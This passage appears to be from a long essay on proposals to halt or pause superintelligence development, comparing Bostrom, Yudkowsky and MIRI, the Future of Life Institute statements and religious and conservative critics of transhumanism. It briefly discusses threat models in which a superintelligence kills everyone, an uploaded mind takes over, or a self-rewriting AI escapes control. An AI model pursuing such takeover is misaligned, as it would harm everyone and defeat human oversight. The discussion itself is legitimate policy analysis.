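Someone who counts possible lives across the universe will choose a value of *s* close to zero. For that person, a permanent halt is almost as bad as extinction, so a 25% chance that a halt becomes permanent is enough to make it worse than a 30% risk of killing everyone. Someone who thinks human life is already most of what matters might choose 0.9 and prefer never to build superintelligence, while agreeing with the first person about every danger and probability. Kass or McKibben might put *s* above 1, in which case even a perfectly safe superintelligence wouldn't be worth having.

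The example also shows how long a delay Bostrom's original values can justify. With no chance of permanence, a halt of about 250 years would be better than building now if it reduced the risk from 30% to 10%. A twenty-year halt would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk to just under 29%. If the twenty-year halt had a 10% chance of becoming permanent, with *s* at 0.01, it would have to reduce the risk to about 21%.

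Danger, as well as values, could be a reason for a permanent ban. If a superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, and research could never change that, building it would be worth 0 at any date. Never building it would then be best even if *s* were 0.01. A transhumanist who wants people to build it eventually must therefore believe that the safety problem has a solution.

### What would end the halt

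In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organised an open letter calling for all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay *Time* published the same month, he wrote that the moratorium on large new training runs "needs to be indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions.

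Yudkowsky called for an "indefinite" halt, which is a weaker word than "permanent". He set no date or formal test for ending it, but his reason for stopping was that "we are not ready", which implies that the halt could end if people became ready. He thought it might reasonably take at least thirty years to learn how to make a superhuman intelligence that wouldn't kill everyone. He also reported that when people outside the industry first heard about the risk of extinction, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build AGI. He found this saner than the reactions he had met inside the industry for twenty years. His view of that instinct had changed a good deal since 2001, when he explained the wish to give up AI as the mistake of someone running from a threat.

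His institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was more explicit about its long-term aim in 2024. In a report footnote quoted in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, it said that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic", which is the stagnation clause in ordinary language. MIRI wanted humanity to build them, "but only once we know how to do so safely".

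Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made their case to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They asked for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better AI algorithms. Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that their proposed treaty has no time limit, although they seem to favour building superintelligence after presumably a very long delay. They would still end the ban only when somebody knows how to build it safely, which they don't expect to happen soon.

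Truthdig accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding that they want superintelligence to be built eventually. It argues that their book's title would naturally lead readers to conclude that nobody should ever build it, when Yudkowsky and Soares mean that nobody should build it yet. The criticism has some merit, because a campaign gains supporters by leaving its final aim vague. But MIRI had published the aim, and a treaty without a time limit is hard to reconcile with the article's claim that the two want superintelligence as quickly as possible.

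The article calls for a permanent ban and gives both kinds of reasons that the example allows. It questions whether anyone could keep control of a system that constantly rewrites itself, and compares the hope of doing so to the search for a perpetual motion machine. The analogy doesn't prove the point, because a law of physics forbids perpetual motion and nobody has found a similar law about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the problem "is possible to solve in principle" is also unproven.

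The article's other reason concerns values. It predicts that even a well-controlled superintelligence will lead to posthumans who replace our species, and it quotes Yudkowsky saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get godlike beings who cared about each other and had fun. He added that people don't face this choice. Still, anyone who accepts Cohen and Nebel's objection to replacement has a reason to reject the trade even as a hypothetical, and to ask who will decide what the safe superintelligence is for.

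The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, also organised by the Future of Life Institute, would give that decision partly to the public. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include people from both sides of the enhancement debate.

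MIRI's condition is about knowledge, so a small group of experts could in principle decide that they had met it. Requiring public buy-in gives people the authority to refuse a superintelligence indefinitely, even one they believe is safe, simply because they don't want it. A transhumanist who expects the public to agree eventually can read the statement as a call for a pause. Somebody who shares Kass's views and expects the public never to agree can read it as permanent forgoing that each generation has to renew. This ambiguity probably made the statement easier to sign. The statement names nobody to judge whether either condition has been met, so the two groups could later disagree over whether to lift the ban.

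In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed something milder in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, the companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and countries to cooperate. Earlier that year, Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* had grouped an earlier essay by Amodei with Bostrom's paper as arguments for speeding up AI, a position Haggstrom called abhorrent. Amodei's September proposal would slow the companies without stopping them, so the practical question is how fast they may go at each stage.

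### Bostrom's shorter pause

Bostrom favors a shorter wait than Yudkowsky. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he recommends moving quickly until AGI is technically possible and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He expects safety research to make only moderate progress until researchers have the AGI system itself to study. Once they have it, he assumes they will learn very fast for some weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, at the earlier rate for several years, and very slowly after that. On these assumptions, a pause of months or a few years would provide most of the benefit.

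The shape of this curve is an assumption, but a plausible one, because engineers usually learn more from a real machine than from theories about it. The plan also requires a company to hold a working AGI and not use it, despite pressure from its rivals. Yudkowsky would reply that the pause comes too late if the system is already dangerous while people are studying it.

Bostrom settled on a short pause partly because he considered only people now alive, some of whom would die during a long one. His simplest model assumes that people have forty more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If we put the invented risks of 30% and 10% into that model, people now alive can expect 980 more years if someone builds superintelligence now and 780 if they halt for twenty years first, so the halt is the worse option here, though it was the better one in the earlier example. If no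 one ever builds it, they can expect only forty. Permanent forgoing is therefore a mistake whether we count only people now alive or all future lives, but the case for a long pause is strong only if we count all future lives.

Bostrom doesn't claim that the interests of existing people settle the matter. In his introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had meant to analyse the question from the standpoint of existential risk too, but put it off because the text was already too long.

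### How a pause might become permanent

The chance that a pause would become permanent played a large role in the example, and it worries Bostrom too. He thinks a brief moratorium could become what he calls a "permaban", or that governments might keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent.

He suggests two ways this could happen without anybody intending it. People often dread an unpleasant event far more when it is near, like a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. When the launch date arrived, they might postpone it, then feel the same reluctance on the new date. Alternatively, the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades. By the time those decades had passed, younger people with the same preference would have replaced them.

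The chance that a pause becomes permanent also depends on who imposes it. If the leading company stops to take extra precautions, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government can make everyone in its territory wait longer, and Bostrom thinks it is more likely to wait too long if a popular movement has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. He considers an international prohibition the most likely to become permanent, because tight enforcement would leave nowhere to continue the work. This is awkward for Yudkowsky, because the features that would make his treaty effective would also make it hard to end.

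Past moratoria give mixed evidence about whether pauses end. In 1974 biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed the work under safety rules within about two years. The American government stopped funding certain experiments on making viruses more dangerous in October 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017. But the International Whaling Commission agreed in 1982 to halt commercial whaling and to review the decision by 1990, and the ban is still in force. Commercial demand for whales had fallen and much of the public thought that killing them was wrong, so there was less pressure to start again.

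Even the whaling ban has been short compared with what Bostrom means by permanent. To cause stagnation in his sense, a ban on superintelligence would have to outlast every change of government and opinion until humanity died out or lost the ability to build one. That seems to require something like the unbreakable world government in his 2002 paper. A ban lasting a century is easier to imagine, and people who care about all future generations should find it tolerable if they use the time well. The chance of a literally permanent ban therefore seems lower than the example's 21% threshold, although nobody can estimate it reliably.

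### Cleverer people before cleverer machines

Yudkowsky wants people to use the pause to make themselves more intelligent. Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest genetically engineering a team of exceptionally clever people to help the world through the transition to superintelligence. This brings human enhancement back into AI safety as a way to prepare for the end of the pause.

Yudkowsky had set enhancement aside because of timing, and a worldwide halt removes that objection. He also thinks that existing researchers are slow at the safety problem and can't tell a good solution from a bad one. With most technologies they could find out by trying, but a failed attempt at superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. He hopes that much cleverer people would recognise when a plan wasn't going to work and refuse to go ahead.

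He prefers to start with people because they already have human values. A clever child still grows up with affection, boredom and a sense of fairness without her parents having to specify them, whereas the builders of an AI would have to get them right from scratch. This fits his old argument that human values are too complicated to fit in a short list.

In 2002, Bostrom had also counted intelligence augmentation among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, because it could help people deal with many different dangers. But one of his shrieks begins with an enhanced person. In it, someone copies a human mind into a computer, where it improves itself faster and faster until it can impose its preferences on everybody else. Genetic enhancement is much less likely to lead to such a takeover, since a child takes years to grow up and can't rewrite her own brain overnight.

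The same slowness sets a minimum length for the halt. Even if scientists had a safe method today, the first enhanced researchers would need more than twenty years to grow up and learn the subject. Embryo selection, the existing method, is also weak. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos might raise a child's IQ by eleven or twelve points if scientists knew the relevant genes well. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that the genetic predictors then available would give a gain of only about two and a half points. Producing people far cleverer than today's best scientists would probably require either several generations of selection on cells in a laboratory or accurate editing at a great many places in the genome, and no one can do either safely in people.

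Smarter people might also not be more cautious, which was the weakness in Yudkowsky's 2001 argument about bright researchers. People who are better at seeing why an AI would be dangerous are probably also better at building one, and a few of them might break the ban.

A critic of enhancement could support the halt but object to using it this way. Kass objected to parents who make a child to a pattern, and these children would be born with a task on which everybody's survival might depend. Yudkowsky could answer that nobody would have to force them to take it up, and that they would benefit from their intelligence whatever they chose to do. But the plan fails if none of them takes up the task, so their parents and governments would have a strong reason to pressure them.

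## Where the two camps stand on AI today

In March 2026, two people from opposite sides of the enhancement debate signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Ari Schulman edits *The New Atlantis*, the journal that republished Charles Rubin's attack on Bostrom's posthumans, and Malo Bourgon runs MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute. The declaration calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, the same two conditions as in the statement of October 2025.

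### Who joined the alliance

The Future of Life Institute organised both texts. The religious signers of the October statement included the American evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, whom Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes as the Pope's adviser on AI. The conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed alongside Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The institute's page for the *Statement on Superintelligence* later listed 71,390 signatures.

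The March declaration is longer, with 33 principles, and its supporters include trade unions, churches and parents' groups. Several signers come from the critics' side of the enhancement debate or close to it. Ryan T. Anderson is president of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, the first publisher of *The New Atlantis*. Michael Baggot is a priest who teaches bioethics in Rome, and Joe Allen wrote *Dark Aeon* (2023), a book attacking transhumanism. But the signers also include David Wood, who chairs the London Futurists and has written a book defending transhumanism, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded much of the research in AI safety.

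Few environmentalists have signed compared with religious figures and conservatives, although McKibben had given environmentalists a reason to join twenty years earlier in *Enough*. Mary Robinson, the former Irish president who campaigns on climate change, signed in October, and a director of the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network signed in March.

The institute's own polls suggest wide support. In the first, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. In March 2026, 69% of 1,004 likely voters wanted it prohibited until proven safe. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported the present, unregulated development of AI. That 95% presumably includes undecided people and people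 who want some rules but also want their country to win.

People can sign the declaration for very different reasons. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that AI safety's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears, and the declaration gives as much space to childhood, jobs and family life as to losing control of a superintelligence. What the critics and the transhumanists have each said about AI is therefore better evidence of how much they agree than the list of signatories.

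### Fukuyama on rights and power

In early 2025, more than twenty years after *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama still thought biotechnology was the more fundamental challenge, as he told Walker in the interview *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*. He repeated that human rights rest on human nature, which genetic engineering could change. He admitted that the internet had been far more disruptive than he expected in the 1990s, but he saw it as changing people's behaviour and not the people themselves.

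Walker tested the idea of Factor X by asking about Neanderthals. Fukuyama replied that if a related species never developed past the mental age of seven, we should protect it from cruelty but could reasonably deny it the vote, as we do with children. He also suspected that dogs and other animals have parts of Factor X that people once thought uniquely human. These answers bring him closer to Hughes, because he now bases at least some rights on what a creature can do.

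He remained much more sceptical than Hughes about machines, and extended his older argument about rights to them. A chatbot can already pass for a person in conversation, but he thought this showed nothing about whether it feels anything. Engineers could build a robot with a heat sensor that pulls its hand out of a flame as we do, without feeling pain. The belief that a computer becomes conscious once it is as big as a brain seemed to him one of the largest unproven assumptions there is.

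His worry about power is newer. He expected that people would eventually let machines make life-and-death decisions about other people, and thought this would be a sharper problem for society than the way computers process information now. This connects with his work on bureaucracy. In the same interview, he explained that an organisation should delegate more authority to more capable staff, so economists at the Federal Reserve can have wide discretion while airport security officers need simple rules. He didn't apply this to AI, but if capability were the only test, a superintelligence should get more authority than anybody. The rule works for central bankers because they also share most of their society's aims and can lose their jobs. AI safety researchers doubt that either condition would hold for a superintelligence.

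Later in 2025 Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, attacked the hope that AI will make economies grow by 10 or 20% a year. He argued that obstacles other than a shortage of intelligence hold growth back. Designers have to build things, watch them fail and try again, and the planet has limited land, water and energy. Politics is another obstacle. Everyone knows what a good city water system looks like, but residents don't want higher bills, workers fear for their jobs, and in some poor cities armed gangs make money by reselling water. Even a superintelligent machine might have no way to overcome this.

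This is a good argument against the forecasts of explosive growth, and it has little to do with human nature or dignity. It is much less reassuring about danger, which the essay doesn't discuss, because wrecking a water system requires nobody's agreement. And if people hand machines real power, as Fukuyama expected, a machine could deal with the unions and the gangs in ways an adviser can't.

### *The New Atlantis* against Friendly AI

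*The New Atlantis* took up AI safety long before most conservatives had heard of it. In the summer of 2011, Adam Keiper, one of the journal's founders, and Schulman attacked Yudkowsky's project directly in *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*. They admitted that discussing the morals of imaginary machines might be a waste of time, but they took the subject seriously because transhumanists now had think tanks and a presence at Oxford, and armed drones were already becoming more autonomous.

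Keiper and Schulman first criticized Yudkowsky's description of a friendly AI as one that does what you ask, doesn't cause involuntary pain, death, bodily change or intrusion, and tries to prevent them when it sees them happening. They thought this was nearly the same as the first two of Asimov's laws of robotics, except that the machine would want to obey. They imagined a child asking a friendly robot babysitter for ice cream. The request seems harmless, but too much ice cream is bad for children, some fat is good for them, and this child may not have eaten dinner or may be very sad. The robot would have to settle questions in medicine, psychology and parenting before it could guarantee the right answer. In a harder case, an armed robot can stop a man from shooting somebody only by shooting him first, so it breaks the rule whatever it does.

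They thought more computing power wouldn't solve such cases, because people disagree about how to value even the outcomes they can predict. Guaranteeing ethical behaviour would require finishing moral philosophy first, and they believed moral reasoning is "always essential but unfinished".

Yudkowsky had already answered part of this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which proposes that the AI work out what people would want if they knew more, so that programmers needn't solve ethics in advance. The plan works only if people's better-informed wishes agree enough, which Keiper and Schulman doubted. The two sides agreed more on the practical question than the essay's tone suggests. Both thought that a few rules would never capture what matters to human beings, and that anyone who promised a safely moral machine was probably fooling himself.

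Keiper and Schulman also objected that "a being lacking longings very similar to our own cannot be our friend". They took this from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that living things have purposes because they have needs, such as hunger, and must act to stay alive. A machine without needs might protect our freedom without understanding why we want it. This may be right about friendship, but safety requires less, because it is possible to look after a creature well without sharing its desires, as vets do with cows.

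Keiper and Schulman's last argument comes closest to the views of Kass, who in later life turned mostly to the Hebrew Bible and published a long study of Exodus in 2021. If the friendly machines work, they argued, people might use their leisure to paint, garden and pray, or they might become like the fat, idle passengers in the film *WALL-E*. They thought both futures distorted human life, which they placed between the beasts and the gods. Schulman made the same point about Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* when The New Atlantis introduced the essay. The robots in the play rebel, but Schulman thought their makers would have been in trouble even if the robots had worked perfectly, because people would have had less and less to do.

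This extends the objections in *Beyond Therapy* from drugs to machines, and it is stronger for machines. An athlete on drugs still has to run the race, whereas a superintelligence could do nearly everything for us. Safety research can't remove this objection. Yudkowsky addressed the problem in a 2009 series of posts about what would make a good future enjoyable, and wanted a superintelligence to leave people challenges of their own. Keiper and Schulman could reply that a challenge loses its point when everybody knows the machine could meet it instantly.

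In 2023 Schulman warned the journal's readers that the latest AI might be "the real deal", although ignoring the industry's promises had been sensible for decades. He signed the declaration in 2026.

### McKibben, Sandel and the Vatican

McKibben extended the argument of *Enough* to AI in *Falter* (2019). He asks whether "the human game", his term for all of culture and ordinary life, may be coming to an end. Climate change might destroy the conditions it depends on, while genetic engineering and AI might make it pointless, much as engineered endurance would spoil a marathon. He discusses the fear that an AI will destroy us in pursuit of some trivial goal, but he is at least as worried about machines that leave people with nothing worth doing. His remedy, as in *Enough*, is restraint. He thinks people are unusual in being able to decide against doing something they can do. He has since added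 an environmental objection, absent from *Enough*, to the electricity that data centres use.

Sandel, who teaches a Harvard course on AI and biotechnology, has concentrated on human judgment. In 2020 he told the *Harvard Gazette* that the hardest question is whether some important decisions need an element of human judgment that no machine can supply. He was thinking of courts, employers and banks that use algorithms to assess people. He also warned that a biased decision looks more scientific when it comes from a computer. This is mostly a new argument, because it concerns who or what should have control, while his argument about gifts was that some things should stay outside anyone's control.

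The Catholic Church has connected AI with transhumanism more directly than any of these writers. In *Laudate Deum* (2023), a letter mainly about climate change, Pope Francis complained that recent technology, including AI, starts from the idea of a human being whose abilities can expand without limit. Two Vatican departments set out the fuller position in *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025). They teach that human intelligence belongs to a living body and to relationships with other people and with God, so a machine that performs human tasks doesn't have it. They also say that a person's worth doesn't depend on skills or mental achievements. The Church has long given this answer to theories that base moral status on capacities, and it protects disabled people whether they are compared with clever machines or with enhanced humans.

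*Antiqua et Nova* also makes a religious version of the complaint about playing God. It says that people who look to a superhuman machine for meaning are committing idolatry, and that since they made the machine, they are really worshipping humanity. A nonreligious reader can ignore the charge of idolatry and still recognise the danger of trusting a machine too much because it seems wise. The document also mentions that AI weapons might threaten humanity's survival, and Francis had asked for a binding AI treaty in his peace message for 2024. But the Vatican departments didn't call for a ban on superintelligence, and Benanti's signature doesn't commit the Church to one. Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, has kept the subject prominent. He said he chose his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution and AI now poses similar challenges to dignity and work.

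### Transhumanists for and against a halt

Leading transhumanists disagree about slowing AI, so transhumanism by itself doesn't determine what people think about it. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt, Bostrom wants a short pause near the end of development, and Wood signed a call for prohibition. Kurzweil and More oppose even a brief pause.

Kurzweil explained in 2023 why he hadn't signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". He thought that limit was too vague, and that anyone who stopped would fall behind companies and countries that carried on. He also didn't want to delay progress in medicine, education and renewable energy. The first two reasons are practical, and Russell or any other AI researcher might give them. The third has more to do with transhumanism, because Kurzweil expects AI to help defeat ageing. In *The Singularity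 Is Nearer* (2024) he also predicted that people will merge with AI by connecting their brains to computers. Someone who expects to become part of the superintelligence has less reason to fear it as a rival, but only if the merger happens before superintelligence arrives, and AI has been advancing much faster than brain implants.

More opposed the AI pause proposed in 2023 on the principles he had used against Joy. In his newsletter he argued that people who dwell on existential risk ignore the "existential opportunity", including the chance that AI will save people who would otherwise die of ageing. As early as 2002, in an exchange with Kurzweil, he doubted that a Singularity would come suddenly and instead expected a series of surges, with institutions and markets slowing progress between them. If he is right, his Proactionary Principle is reasonable because people can correct mistakes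 as they go, which Yudkowsky thinks they won't be able to do. They disagree much more about how AI will develop than about whether people should live for centuries.

Hughes distrusted the idea of the Singularity. His chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 collection that also contained Yudkowsky's, compared hopes and fears about superintelligence with religious beliefs about the end of the world. Such beliefs can make people passive, or persuade them that a small enlightened group will save everyone. He preferred ordinary politics, with governments and international bodies regulating dangerous technology. He and his institute, the IEET, also gave much of their attention to jobs. In 2017 he and Kevin LaGrandeur edited a book on how automation would affect work, and a basic income was one of its main proposals. Fukuyama told Walker that a basic income would never succeed, because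 people get their dignity from being useful. Hughes's approach allows governments to slow AI, but gives no special reason to prefer a complete halt.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later led Humanity+, the renamed World Transhumanist Association, had broken with the Singularity Institute by 2010. The institute argued that most possible superhuman minds would not care enough about human values to keep us around. *Ben Goertzel* (2010), a LessWrong post, quotes his reply that this makes sense "if you accept the premises", which he did not. Even so, in 2011 he suggested building an "AI Nanny", a moderately superhuman system that would watch over the world and hold back the Singularity until people understood it better. Keiper and Schulman cited this as proof that a transhumanist future would have no room for liberty. They had a point about liberty, but the proposal also shows that a committed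 transhumanist who thought Yudkowsky's fears exaggerated could still see some value in delay.

These men are too few and too prominent to show whether transhumanists are on average keener on fast progress than other people, but they do show that being a transhumanist isn't enough to predict someone's view. All of them welcome human enhancement, yet they disagree about how likely the first superintelligence is to kill everyone, how suddenly it will arrive, and whether rivals would respect a halt. Transhumanism matters more to what they see as the harms of waiting, which for Kurzweil and More include the deaths of people who might have lived to see the cures.

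### Whether anyone should ever build it

The October statement's two conditions allowed people with different final aims to sign. The campaign's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), collects some of their reasons. Bengio wants scientists to find out how to build systems that cannot harm people so that we can "safely advance toward superintelligence". Russell says the proposal is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, but a demand for adequate safety measures.

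Moore calls the creation of superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary". Research might one day remove the danger, but it couldn't make an immoral act moral, so his position looks much more like giving up the technology permanently than Russell's does. He doesn't explain in the press release what makes it immoral. The actor Stephen Fry calls superintelligence "a frontier too far" and says that by definition we could neither understand nor control it. But the campaign defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, which doesn't by itself rule out understanding or controlling it. The researchers are trying to find out whether people could control such an AI.

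Moore, Fry and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who also signed, all argue that we don't need superintelligence because narrower AI tools can cure diseases and solve practical problems. This is probably their best argument, since it can persuade people who don't share Moore's religion. But it requires the tools to deliver most of the benefits without becoming dangerous themselves, and nobody knows whether they can. Designing one drug may need only a specialised program, but a cure for ageing might need something closer to a general scientist. If the tools fall short, Kurzweil would lose nearly everything he hopes for, while someone content with a normal lifespan would lose little.

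Other advocates of permanently forgoing the technology think it can't be made safe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who signed the March declaration, argued in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that people can't reliably predict what a more intelligent agent will do, or check every future version of a program that rewrites itself. A safety system would also have to work forever, since one failure could be final. The protest group StopAI, which demands a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, makes a similar argument. If this argument is correct, even the thirty or more years of further research that Yudkowsky thinks people might need wouldn't find a way to make the machine safe, and he should agree that nobody ought to build it.

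The limits Yampolskiy identifies are real, but they don't by themselves justify a permanent ban. A chess player can't predict a stronger opponent's moves but can predict that she will try to win. Similarly, engineers who were confident of a machine's aims might not have to foresee its actions. They would need to be confident that those aims would survive every change the machine made to itself, and at present nobody can establish even what a much simpler system is aiming at. This is a strong reason for a halt, but it supports a permanent ban only if the difficulty can never be overcome, and a halt would give researchers time to find out.

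Moore and Bengio would take different positions only if scientists announced a consensus. Bengio could then support going ahead, while Moore would have reason to campaign to persuade the public not to consent.

### Whether the allies want enhanced humans

The allies already disagree in public about transhumanism. In the preamble to the March declaration, the signers condemn an "influential fringe" that advocates "altering or replacing humanity itself". *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes a harsher criticism from Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, who accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families".

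Replacing humanity is very different from altering it. A few people in the AI industry welcome replacement. Elon Musk says that Google co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of future digital minds. Yudkowsky and his colleagues are trying to prevent that replacement. But transhumanism's main aim has always been to alter humanity, at least for those who want it, and Yudkowsky and Soares now want genetically enhanced people to work on AI safety. Bourgon and Wood therefore signed a text whose opening paragraph seems to condemn beliefs held by MIRI's founder and by Wood himself. They may have read "altering humanity" as something done to everybody without consent, which few transhumanists defend. Toscano's allies can just as easily read it as a rejection of germline engineering.

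*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* also conflicts with what most transhumanists used to say about machines. One of its principles is that AI systems must never have legal personhood, and that nobody should design them so that they deserve it. Most of the members who answered the World Transhumanist Association's 2005 survey had supported rights for harmless robots that think and feel as we do. The second half of the principle softens the conflict, since people who never build such a robot can't wrong it. Joseph Vukov, whose criterion of personhood leaves room for a sophisticated robot, could sign the declaration for that reason. But if somebody built one anyway, the first half would deny legal standing to what he would regard as a person. Another principle, that people must always be able to switch off a powerful AI, contradicts the list of machine rights that alarmed Wesley Smith in 2012. On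 these points AI safety researchers have moved a long way towards the critics, but out of concern for safety, not because they think only humans can matter.

None of the 33 principles deals with gene editing, embryo selection or life extension. This omission made sense because the signers could not have agreed on these topics. The Vatican's 2008 instruction *Dignitas Personae* rejects genetic engineering for anything but medical treatment, on the ground that it encourages a eugenic outlook. Yudkowsky thinks the deaths of old generations are a catastrophe, while Fukuyama told Walker that life extension is a bad idea, even though everyone wants it for themselves, because societies change partly through those deaths.

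The coalition can put off this argument while its members are only trying to stop superintelligence. If they succeeded, the argument would become urgent, because MIRI's founder wants to use the halt to produce smarter people, and many of the Christians who helped win the halt would want to stop that too.
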